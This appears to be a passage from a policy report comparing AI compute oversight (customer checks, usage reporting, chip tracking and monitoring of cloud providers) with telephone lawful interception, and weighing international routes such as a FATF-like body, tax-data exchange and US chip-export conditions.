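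Public statistics are the weakest protection for any one person. Only nine of the 29 governments in Vodafone's 2014 report published totals, and counting methods differ so much that the company warns against comparing countries. In its example, a single warrant for five people, each with several devices and accounts, could count as one case or more than a hundred. Vodafone's *Country-by-Country Disclosure 2015-16* (2016) reports difficulty persuading governments and other operators to adopt a consistent method. Some governments also limit what companies may publish. AT&T's *Transparency Report* can give the number of national security letters, a type of FBI demand for customer records, only as a range, which was 0 to 499 for the second half of 2025.

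Totals can show a trend, as in the Russian figures, where courts approved 58% more interceptions in 2013 than in 2009. But those figures leave out any tap that an officer started without going to court. Court approval, audits and statistics all depend on somebody outside the agency knowing that an interception took place, so having the operator activate interceptions and keeping reliable logs restrain abuse more than the other safeguards do.

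### What compute records could reveal

A billing record for AI chips could be valuable to the wrong person even though it contains no conversations. Suppose Tamarack, the imaginary company with 10,000 rented H100s, triples its order in March. A competitor with access to the report could guess that a larger model was coming and roughly when. If the customer were a defence ministry renting from a foreign-owned cloud, another government would learn the size and timing of a military project from the same figures. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell to foreign public bodies.

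Dissidents and journalists rarely rent hundreds of AI chips, so a high compute threshold would exempt them from identity checks. But the checks that the United States proposed in January 2024 would have covered every foreign customer of an American cloud provider, even an exiled newspaper that only hosted its website there. A repressive government that copied the rule could use its own providers' records to find out who ran an opposition website.

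Governments may also put the information to new uses. The American plan for identity checks was first aimed at hackers, then grew to cover AI training. That change was public and had a reasonable purpose, but other changes might be secret or lack a good reason. Russian law allowed interception to deal with threats to "economic or ecological security" and left the authorities wide discretion over what counted. If a compute law contained a similar phrase, an official could use it to pass a foreign developer's usage data to a domestic rival, or to threaten to cut off a company that had criticised the government. The temptation would be greater where the state owned a competing cloud. No such case is publicly known, but hardly any government collects these records yet.

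The main reply is that the records are coarse and cover very few customers. Heim and colleagues have in mind workloads that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. A monthly total of chip-hours reveals far less than a recording of somebody's calls. It also reveals less than the list in the Italian envelope, which was harmful because it described one man's private life. Tamarack's bill, by contrast, describes a company large enough to afford lawyers.

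This works well for personal privacy but less well for trade secrets, because a small group is hard to make anonymous. If only two companies in a country pass the threshold and the government publishes their combined use, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's exactly. An authority could safely publish how many requests it made, but often not how much compute they involved.

The reply also depends on where lawmakers set the threshold. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour for each chip, the 758 H100s that pass the American licensing threshold would cost about $1.1 million a month to rent. Many customers of that size are far from the frontier of AI, and some could be universities or media companies. More detailed records would reveal more about all of them. Second-by-second power readings, for instance, could show a competitor when a company's training run had failed and how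 long it took to restart.

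## Which lessons from telephone interception apply to AI compute?

Hardly anyone has compared compute oversight with telephone interception in detail. Most of the published argument is instead about the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with a built-in way for the government to read what it encrypted. No published work seems to test the interception standards against compute condition by condition, so most of the conclusions below are inferences from the two histories, and no author has yet had to defend them.

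### Who has drawn the comparison

Heim and colleagues briefly mention telecom data-retention laws, along with airlines' passenger records and banks' checks on money laundering. They draw mainly on finance as a model, as two of them, Egan and Heim, did earlier in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023).

The closest comparison comes from a law-review article, *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025). It likens the question of whether to force providers to look at customers' data to the long dispute over encryption backdoors, and it likens total compute use to the telephone numbers a person dials, which American law protects much less than conversations.

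Infrastructure as a service is the layer that matters most for compute oversight, but a 2016 study by the American standards body ATIS, *Cloud Services Impacts on Lawful Interception Study*, found that it was "quite unlikely" to need interception. Police want to listen to people, and people talk through services built on top of the rented machines, such as internet telephony.

The Clipper chip has come up in debate over the Chip Security Act, an American bill that would require companies to verify the location of advanced AI chips. In November 2026 senators were considering including it in the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* notes that officials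 repeatedly called Clipper secure until a researcher found a major flaw in 1994. It warns that tracking functions could give attackers a similar way in.

CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that Nvidia's security chief also cited Clipper as a warning when he denied a Chinese accusation that the company's H20 chips contained a backdoor. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) used the same example against the bill. Only the blogger Muffett makes the link to the telephone break-ins, in a one-line warning about attacks like Salt Typhoon in *Chips Security Act gains industry support*.

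The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* rejects the comparison with Clipper. It says the location checks would not read any data, and that a software update could add them to existing chips. Companies would hold the location records and alert the government only if they had credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. Not reading data is a real difference from Clipper. Leaving the records with companies is less reassuring, because the intruders in Athens and in the Salt Typhoon case broke into systems that private companies ran.

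### A smaller industry with one dominant supplier

Compute is easier to organise than telephony in one respect, the number of companies involved. About 1,400 American carriers asked for extensions in the first round under CALEA, whereas five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute. Sovereign clouds add more, but most of these companies buy the same equipment.

A few manufacturers of telephone exchanges built interception into products they sold worldwide, which did much to spread the standards. The AI chip industry is even more concentrated. One company, Taiwan's TSMC, made over 90% of the world's advanced chips as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, and Nvidia designs most of the ones sovereign clouds buy. Nvidia's chips already report much of the data a usage counter would need.

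But a telephone company that distrusted Ericsson could buy from Nortel or Lucent, while a sovereign cloud has few alternatives to Nvidia. Foreign governments may readily suspect American hardware, as China's accusation about the H20 shows. A reporting format from an international standards body, with software that each country can inspect, would probably meet less resistance than a feature that Nvidia added at Washington's request.

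In both industries the state asks private companies to do work that earns them nothing, so they have reason to exaggerate its difficulty. One carrier probably did so when it asked the FBI for $170 million. The same may be true of chip tracking. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the requirements of a chip-tracking bill "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, told reporters that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Governments will need their own engineers to judge such claims.

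### Which country gets the report?

A telephone operator needed a licence and equipment in the country it served, so the police had a local company to approach. ATIS still lists a requirement that the operator copy communications in the same jurisdiction as the court that issued the order.

Compute customers aren't tied to a place in this way, which is why BIS issued its November 2026 rule on remote access. Suppose Tamarack, the imaginary Irish company with a parent in Shenzhen, rents chips in Malaysia from an American provider. Malaysia has authority over the building, the United States over the provider, Ireland over the customer and China over the parent. All four could claim the report. The telephone standards include no way to rank such claims, because they left cross-border orders to treaties. A shared format could have a field for each country, but lawmakers would still have to decide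 who receives the report.

### No suspect, and no need for secrecy

Telephone interception starts with a suspect, identified by name or number in an order, whereas a compute report covers every customer above a certain size, suspected or not. A judge therefore has no individual case to approve, which removes one of the main safeguards against abuse.

The nearest telecom precedent is the EU directive, struck down by the Court of Justice in 2014, that made operators keep everyone's call records. The case against compute reports is weaker, since they would cover a small number of companies instead of nearly the whole population. Heim and colleagues point out that privacy laws such as the EU's protect individuals' data strictly but usually put fewer limits on data about companies. Still, without a judge reviewing each case, the statute has to protect customers by setting the reporting threshold,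 what a report contains and how it may be used.

Interception has to be secret, which is another difference that favours compute and one that the published debate has largely overlooked. ATIS requires that interception be undetectable to the target, to unauthorised employees and even to another provider whose equipment carries the service. This is partly why interception functions are so hard to test and audit.

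A routine compute report doesn't have to be secret from the company it describes. Tamarack could receive a copy of every report about its own use, so it could correct mistakes and would notice if a provider had reported more than the law allowed. Lawmakers could require such copies unless a court orders an exception. Companies would then have a protection that people under surveillance can have only afterwards, if at all.

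### Totals instead of conversations

Most compute proposals involve collecting identities and quantities, not content. American law has treated this distinction as important since the Supreme Court decided *Smith v. Maryland* in 1979. The court held that callers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the numbers they dial, because they give those numbers to the telephone company, which records them for its own business purposes.

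Lu argues that the same reasoning probably covers how much compute a customer buys and the customer's usage logs. Customers' data is different, especially if they have encrypted it or use confidential computing. She thinks they could then reasonably expect privacy even though the data is on someone else's machines.

The boundary may move as records become more detailed. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to treat a mobile phone's location history like a list of dialled numbers, partly because location history reveals so much about the phone's owner. A company could make a similar argument about months of second-by-second power readings. Its case would be weaker than that of a person whose movements police had followed, but collecting only a monthly total of chip-hours avoids the question.

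### Networks that had to connect

Telephone companies had to carry one another's calls, so they had agreed on how to number telephones and how to signal the start of a call long before anyone wrote an interception standard. ATIS observes that a call has well-defined parts, such as a caller, a person who answers and a stream of sound, which made a handover standard fairly easy to write. Cloud services have no such common form. Two companies' versions of the same service can differ so much that each might need its own format.

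ATIS considered several ways around this. A provider could send data in its own format and give the police a program to decode it. It could wrap the data in a standard description and leave only the content in its own format. Or engineers could write one standard for each broad class of service, such as messages with named recipients.

Compute reporting would resemble the second option without the content. ATIS was unsure whether one description could fit every cloud service, but rented chips are much easier to describe than online games or social networks. Motivating providers to adopt a common format is harder, because clouds can do business without exchanging anything and a provider may prefer that customers find it difficult to leave. Governments would have to create the pressure that telephone companies faced naturally.

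A common format doesn't by itself give one country access to information held in another. ETSI's interception standards gave police no right to material from operators abroad, but most wiretaps didn't need such a right. Regulators overseeing AI compute do need that right when they have to know a customer's total use across several countries.

Rival states would also distrust each other's figures. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes one scheme that would put verification hardware in data centres and create another data centre, verified by both sides, to analyse the results without revealing secrets. The paper suggests this is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. A shared format would be a small part of such a scheme.

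### What the history supports for reporting

The telephone standards are most useful for the reporting duty. Much of what ETSI specified for a call record has a counterpart in compute, as the table shows.

| In the telephone standard | Counterpart in a compute report |
|---|---|
| Identifier agreed for the target | Customer number that all providers use |
| Worldwide code for the network | Code for the provider and data centre |
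| Call identifier | Contract identifier |
| "Begin", "continue" and "end" records | Start, change and end of a rental |
| Type of service | Chip model |
| No equivalent | Quantity, unit and conversion method |
| No equivalent | Customer's ultimate owner |

Agreeing on a unit of measurement is the most urgent of these. The number of chips and their total processing performance (TPP) would be the easiest measures to agree on, because neither requires an estimate of how heavily the chips were used.

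The long dispute over CALEA's "punchlist" shows the risk of waiting for agreement on everything. A compute standard could begin with the billing fields and add estimates of operations later. The law should also require providers to register, so that regulators have the complete list they lacked under CALEA.

Requiring providers to report facts is also legally safer than requiring opinions. Lu expects American courts to uphold a duty to report plain transactional data, since companies have only limited free-speech grounds for refusing to disclose uncontroversial facts. The American proposal of January 2024 would also have required providers to report models with capabilities that could help in cyberattacks, and providers might have had to judge those capabilities themselves. Lu thinks courts might examine that requirement more strictly. Relying on providers' judgment would also make reports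 hard to compare, because two providers could judge the same model differently.

A shared format can't make up for a badly chosen threshold. If governments lowered the threshold from 12 million TPP to 4 million, or 253 H100s, Tamarack could no longer escape notice by renting 700 H100s from each of three providers. But it could still do so by dividing the same 2,100 chips among ten providers, at 210 each. Each reduction makes splitting harder but also brings in more customers of no interest to regulators.

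The security risks are manageable because a provider can send the authority a file on a fixed date. The authority needs no connection to the provider's network, and nobody has to install a function that copies customers' data. The authority's collection of reports would then be the most attractive target for attackers, so it should delete reports once it no longer needs them.

### Why KYC needs another model

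Interception standards identify a target by line or account, not by the people behind it. ATIS lists telephone numbers, device numbers and internet addresses as identifiers, and expects a cloud service to use a login name. These are enough to copy the right person's calls, but an official couldn't learn from them that Tamarack belongs to a group in Shenzhen.

KYC therefore needs common rules on ownership before a common format. The American proposal of 2024 concerned the individuals who own or control a customer, while the rule of November 2026 concerns where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Suppose thousands of small shareholders own Tamarack's parent in Shenzhen, and a Canadian manager runs it. A provider applying the first test might record only the Canadian, while one applying the second would record China. Both providers could fill in the same form correctly and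 still give an authority different answers.

Tracking the location of chips would not show who is using them either. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which could belong to Google's regional cloud or to a Chinese shell company training a model, and the location would be the same in both cases.

Telecom history offers a lesson on protecting customer files once a provider has them, since a file of company owners would need the complete access logs that Telecom Italia lacked. Banks have much more relevant experience than telephone companies with the customer checks themselves.

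### What monitoring inherits

Live monitoring is the duty most like interception. It needs equipment or software that continuously observes a customer's activity, and anyone who gains control of that system can observe the customer too. According to The Washington Times (2025), the computer scientist Matt Blaze told American lawmakers in April 2025 that CALEA had made the Salt Typhoon hack possible. *Arguing Against CALEA* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the argument that networks have changed so much since 1994 that illegal eavesdropping is now much easier, and that something like Salt Typhoon was "inevitable".

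Blaze claims more than the public evidence about the hackers shows, but the warning applies to any monitoring system that gives outsiders a permanent view of a data centre.

The severity of the risk depends on what data the system collects. Readings of power and temperature reveal far less than network traffic. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya considers taps on AI data centres likely to be viable. Taps on external links would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's upfront cost, but traffic between chips is harder to tap. Taps would copy traffic as a telephone exchange does, so they would need the same protection against misuse. Ansari finds that engineers have barely examined many of the hardware mechanisms that policy proposals rely on, which is a good reason not to make them compulsory yet.

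Monitoring also raises a legal problem that reporting mostly avoids. The US Constitution's limits on searches normally bind the government, not private companies, but Lu explains that courts may treat a company as the government's agent if it searches mainly to help the authorities. She draws on cases about images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they find them, but not to search for them. Several appeals courts have therefore held that companies that voluntarily scan their customers' files are not government agents. Courts could reach the opposite conclusion if a law ordered cloud companies to inspect training runs.

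American appeals courts disagree about whether an official may open a file without a warrant when software has flagged it but no employee has looked at it. The same question would come up if a classifier flagged a training run and an official wanted to see the data behind it, and many such flags would be false alarms.

With confidential computing, a government would have to choose between asking for limited proofs that don't reveal the data and ordering providers to build a way to access it. Lu argues that such an order would be unconstitutional because it would compel providers to write code that contradicts their own promises of privacy. That argument remains largely untested. Apple made a similar one in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to bypass an iPhone's security, but the FBI got into the phone by other means before the courts had settled the question. The security objection doesn't depend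 on the constitutional one and would apply in any country.

If governments want to inspect a workload more closely, lawful interception offers a model that sets stricter limits than continuous monitoring of all large customers. An authority would need an order that named Tamarack, stated what the authority could inspect and set an end date. An employee of the provider would start the inspection, and a log would record it. The spot checks that Heim and colleagues suggest for less risky activities could work this way. Russian officers had to choose a target before they could listen to a call. Continuous monitoring would remove even that step, although an authority would learn much less from power readings than from a conversation.

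## Who could make the duties common across countries?

No international body is responsible for giving compute providers in different countries the same duties. The telephone standards also don't specify which government should receive a report on a company like Tamarack, the imaginary Irish firm with a parent in Shenzhen. Most published proposals are modeled on finance, where governments have spent decades getting banks in different countries to check and report customers in similar ways. Governments could also attach conditions to chip sales or negotiate with each other directly.

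### What a standards body could settle

A technical body such as ETSI or the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) could define the format of a report, including the code that identifies a customer. It might be able to use an existing code, the 20-character Legal Entity Identifier, which ISO has standardised. Governments backed this identifier after the financial crisis of 2008, when regulators had trouble working out which companies belonged to which banking group. An entry can name a company's direct and ultimate parents, so if two providers recorded Tamarack's code, an official could trace both records to the same group in Shenzhen. But companies supply the information about their parents themselves, and can leave it out if they give a reason.

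Engineers writing a compute standard could not decide which customers a provider must report, or to which government. They also could not make anyone use their reporting format without laws like those that already required telephone operators to intercept calls. A government that ignored the standard would lose nothing, and a state-owned cloud would follow it only if the state wanted it to. Still, agreement would be easier to reach on a technical standard than by any other route, because countries can agree on how to count chips even if they disagree about AI policy.

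### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body, founded by the G7 countries in 1989, that sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. Heim and colleagues suggest a similar body for compute, which would help governments share information and align their rules and enforcement.

FATF's 40 recommendations set out what governments should require of banks and some other businesses, including customer checks, record keeping and reports of suspicious transactions. They are not a treaty, so each country has to write them into its own law. Experts, mostly from other governments, then visit and rate separately whether the laws exist and whether they work. FATF had 39 members in 2022, and nine regional bodies applied the same method to most of the rest of the world.

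FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists. Those on the "grey list" have promised to fix their problems under increased monitoring. The "black list" is for countries FATF considers high-risk, and FATF asks other governments to act against them. In October 2026 FATF took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list and left Iran, North Korea and Burma on the black list (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026). It also warned Vietnam, which stayed on the grey list, about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026).

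This system has been good at getting governments to pass laws. According to FATF (2022), 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. The effectiveness ratings are much worse. Of 120 countries assessed, 97% scored low or moderate on prevention by banks and other businesses, and only 10% had effective supervision. About half had adequate laws on identifying the real owners of companies, but those laws worked well in only 9%. FATF complains that many countries take a "tick box" approach.

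The ownership figures are the most discouraging for compute, because a provider trying to trace Tamarack's owners would face the same shell companies and incomplete registers. The low ratings for businesses are less worrying, because many of the worst performers were estate agents, lawyers and accountants with large numbers of clients, while a compute provider would have to investigate only a few very large customers.

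### What a place on the grey list costs

Grey-listing affects a country through foreign banks, which may cut credit lines or examine payments more closely because their own regulators now see business with that country as riskier. The listing itself doesn't formally restrict any transaction.

Studies disagree about the size of this effect. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an IMF working paper, found a large fall in money coming into listed countries. White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing* cites an estimate of 7.6% of GDP from research that, like the IMF paper, used machine learning. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, estimate a fall of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. Their figure should be smaller because they try to isolate the effect of the listing itself, and banks often start to withdraw earlier, during the evaluation.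 Some older studies, which mostly used annual data, found little or no effect.

Lagarda and Verastegui also find that only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows return after a country leaves the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. The losses are concentrated in developing and emerging economies. These findings are good evidence that a list can put pressure on a government, but not that it reduces crime, which the study did not measure. Other research they review argues that listing can trap poor countries in a cycle of superficial compliance.

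A compute body could copy the evaluations and the lists fairly easily, but it would be harder to find companies that would act on the lists as banks do. A chip seller has no reason to avoid a country with poor records of compute use unless its own government might punish it for selling there. Heim and colleagues also point out that most governments want to stop terrorist financing, while a government that doubts the risks of AI might advertise its light rules to attract investment, much as Ireland attracted multinationals with low taxes. They add that countries with more compute of their own may be less interested in a common approach.

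Common duties would also be hard to enforce against powerful countries. In 2016 FATF's evaluators gave the United States their lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but the country has never been on the grey list. One bad rating is not enough for a listing, so this doesn't prove favouritism. Still, a compute body seems unlikely to list the country that has most of the world's AI chips, and that country's customers would probably take little notice if it did.

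### The tax authorities' shared file

Tax authorities have come closer to a common interface because they agreed on a file format as well as a set of rules. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published its Common Reporting Standard in 2014, and the first authorities exchanged data under it in 2017. More than 100 jurisdictions now take part, including China.

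Suppose an Irish resident opens a bank account in Singapore. The bank asks where she pays tax and records her Irish tax number. Each year it reports her balance and income to the Singaporean tax authority, which sends them to Ireland in a standard electronic format. If the account belongs to a shell company, the bank must identify the people who control it, using definitions based on FATF's. An Irish official can compare the file with her tax return and add up her accounts in several countries. The standard sets no minimum balance for individuals, so she can't avoid reporting by splitting her money among several banks.

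The same design could reveal a customer's total compute, which no single provider sees. If three countries each told Ireland that Tamarack rented 700 H100s, Ireland would know that Tamarack had 2,100 in total. This would work only if providers reported customers that small.

Governments would also have less reason to take part. A tax authority can collect more tax when it learns about its residents' foreign accounts, but Ireland would earn nothing by learning how many chips an Irish company rented in Malaysia. It might then have to do something about a company it would rather leave alone. The American government would probably be the most worried about Tamarack, but it would not receive a report sent to the customer's home country.

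Heim and colleagues suggest a way round this for close allies. An American provider would report a foreign customer to the customer's own government, which would agree to share some information with the United States. The proposal is meant to avoid privacy disputes like those between the United States and the EU, whose top court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data across the Atlantic. The customer's government must be an ally, so the proposal would work for Tamarack only if the provider treated the Irish company as the customer and ignored the parent in Shenzhen.

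### What happened when the United States stayed out

The United States never joined the Common Reporting Standard. It already had the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010, under which foreign banks must report accounts held by Americans or lose 30% of certain payments from the United States. More than 100 governments made agreements with Washington so that their banks could comply. The United States sends some information back, but generally not account balances or the names of the people who own or control a company.

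The economists Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage estimated in 2020 that the OECD standard had cut cross-border deposits in tax havens by more than a tenth. They also found that the United States seemed to be emerging as an attractive place to move such money. The standard therefore had a real effect without the United States, the most important country not to join, but it also gave tax evaders a reason to move their money there.

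The consequences would be worse for compute, because a scheme that left out American data centres would miss most of what it was meant to count. But the American law also helped to create the international standard. Banks had already built systems to find American customers, and the OECD borrowed much of its design from agreements the United States had signed. The ownership checks that foreign data centres must now run under American export law could similarly make a common compute rule easier to introduce, if other governments wanted one.

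The OECD standard exempts governments and central banks but generally not a state-owned bank that takes deposits from the public. A compute rule that followed this approach would apply to a state-owned cloud when it rented chips to outside customers. It would not cover the state's own use, including any models its army or intelligence services trained there.

### Conditions attached to chips

Export conditions are much faster than any of these arrangements. The US government filed its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. The OECD standard took three years to produce its first exchange of data, and FATF took a decade to raise the share of countries with satisfactory laws from 36% to 76%.

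The conditions work abroad because the United States also claims legal control over many advanced chips made elsewhere with American technology. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule keeps this control worldwide. The US government can add a condition without any other government's agreement, and its officials decide whether a buyer has met it. A country that refuses may lose access to the chips. State ownership does not exempt a buyer, as the reporting conditions on G42 and Humain show.

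Heim and colleagues propose using this power to support common oversight through a "club approach", in which countries could buy the most advanced chips only if they adopted the club's rules for compute providers. They compare this to how the United States requires compliance with FATF's standards for full access to its banking system. The approach would supply the pressure that a compute version of FATF would otherwise lack. They warn that it could hurt American chip companies and would work only while the United States and its partners stay ahead in chip technology.

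A condition that one government can impose in three days is also easy to withdraw. The AI Diffusion Rule lasted four months before a new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. A data-centre company that had spent money on compliance staff would have wasted it, and might wait longer before preparing for the next rule. Banks can plan for FATF's requirements with more confidence, partly because no single government can abolish them.

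The current conditions also favour American companies. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes a two-tier system in which local and other non-American operators in Singapore need licences, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google are exempt. For a government that wants a sovereign cloud, this is nearly the opposite of a common duty, because American providers in the same country can get the same chips more easily. A club would need to treat all members' companies equally for members to see its rules as more than American trade policy.

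### Agreements among willing governments

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China, the two countries with the most compute, announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House statement did not define an incident. The statement said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, still called it artificial intelligence in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

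In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government has announced any plan to make compute providers identify customers or report their use. The incident channel is also meant for use after something has gone wrong, whereas compute reports are routine. Neither government would have to tell the other if a Chinese company rented 100,000 chips for a year, or if a state-owned cloud trained a dangerous model without an accident.

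It is unclear how long the dialogue will last. An earlier one met in Geneva in May 2024 but, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, did not survive the change of US administration. Its delegations were also mismatched. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes American technical experts facing Chinese political and foreign-policy officials. It also lists the dialogue's relationship to chip export controls among the questions the two governments still have to settle. That question is especially awkward for compute oversight because China would be discussing shared rules with a country that is trying to limit its supply of chips.

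A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrow subjects such as safety tests, joint exercises, terminology and communication about incidents. Agreeing on how to measure compute might fit under terminology, and it would be useful even if the two countries never exchanged any company's figures.

A wider agreement is unlikely to win American support at the moment. Heim and colleagues recommended taking compute oversight to the G7 and G20, and were encouraged by the declaration that both China and the United States signed at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Since then the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote after the September announcement that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

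The table compares the routes. The entries for FATF and the tax standard show what would happen if governments copied those rules to govern compute.

| Route | Who must agree | Who verifies | A state that stays out | State-owned clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standard | Members of the standards body | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires an audit | Loses nothing | Only if the state adopts the standard |
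| Body like FATF | Member governments, by consensus | Experts from other countries | Risks a public listing and the loss of foreign business | Yes, when they serve customers |
| Exchange like the tax standard | Both governments in each exchange | Peer reviewers; authorities that receive the data | Receives no data, but may attract customers | Yes, when they serve outside customers |
| Chip-export conditions | The exporting government | The exporting government | May lose access to chips | Yes, while they need those chips |
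| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Nobody | Has no part in it | No |

### Reports that reveal less

Governments may be more willing to cooperate if the information they exchange is less sensitive. Heim and colleagues doubt that promises will be enough. In 2017 Microsoft proposed that large technology companies become a neutral "digital Switzerland", but by 2022 it was helping to defend Ukraine's government networks against Russia. That same year, American intelligence law required Microsoft to give access to at least 42,000 accounts. Chinese law also requires companies to help with intelligence work. A foreign customer therefore has reason to worry about what American and Chinese providers know.

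They suggest that providers keep most measurements to themselves and report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That would protect honest customers' trade secrets, but it relies on the provider's judgment, and it would miss a customer that stayed within the limit at each provider but exceeded it in total. To detect such customers, they suggest that providers compare information using techniques that don't expose customers' data. They leave the design to further research and warn that competition law might be an obstacle, because rivals would be sharing information about their clients. They also suggest confidential computing, since a provider that can't read a customer's data can't hand it to a government.

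Heim and colleagues think that a high threshold would make it impractical to split a training run among providers anyway. Each generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the current models, a developer that wants to hide a new one has to divide the work among more than ten providers. With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a run of 10²⁷, each of ten providers would need about 29,000 H100-class chips for 100 days. Even the largest of the EU's planned "AI factories" would be slightly too small. The argument is persuasive for the most powerful models, but not for the American licensing threshold. A customer passes that threshold with 758 H100s, and dozens of providers could help it avoid doing so.

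### Objections from host states and small providers

Host states object that common duties could amount to foreign control. Whyman reports that many governments now insist on full operational control of their clouds, and some on majority local ownership, because they are reassessing their dependence on the United States. A rule that sends their customers' details to Washington would defeat much of the purpose of these requirements. The American government makes a similar objection when other countries propose the rules. Kratsios rejected any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. Less than two months later, the American government told data centres in Malaysia and Brazil to investigate their customers' owners.

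Singapore has been more diplomatic. Garekar reports that its ministries said they were studying the November rule and talking to affected companies. They said Singapore did not condone firms using the country to get round other countries' export controls, but they also wanted "trusted access" to chips for Singaporean companies. A trading centre has its own reasons to keep out smugglers, so it may accept quite demanding duties if it gets something in return.

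A host state may also want help with its own investigations. Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to assist its inquiry into server sales, despite repeated requests. A host state that has to supply information to Washington but can't get any back has a fair grievance. An information exchange like the one tax authorities use would address that grievance better than export conditions do, provided the United States sent as much as it received.

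Small providers worry about the cost. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that new duties could keep smaller companies out of the market and give the largest cloud companies more power. Suppose a compliance team costs $500,000 a year and each chip rents for $2 an hour. A provider that rented out 758 H100s all year would take in about $13.3 million and spend almost 4% of it on compliance. A provider that rented out 100,000 would take in $1.75 billion and spend only 0.3% of it on compliance, even if its team were ten times as expensive.

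Experience in banking suggests that small firms also do the work less well. FATF found that large international banks generally understood their risks, while small institutions often did not and struggled to reduce them. Exempting small providers would save them money, but customers trying to evade the rules would know to use them. Heim and colleagues would rather make compliance cheaper, with public agencies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology setting standards and supporting open-source tools. Shared software would spare a small provider the cost of building its own reporting system, but somebody would still have to find out who owns companies such as Tamarack.
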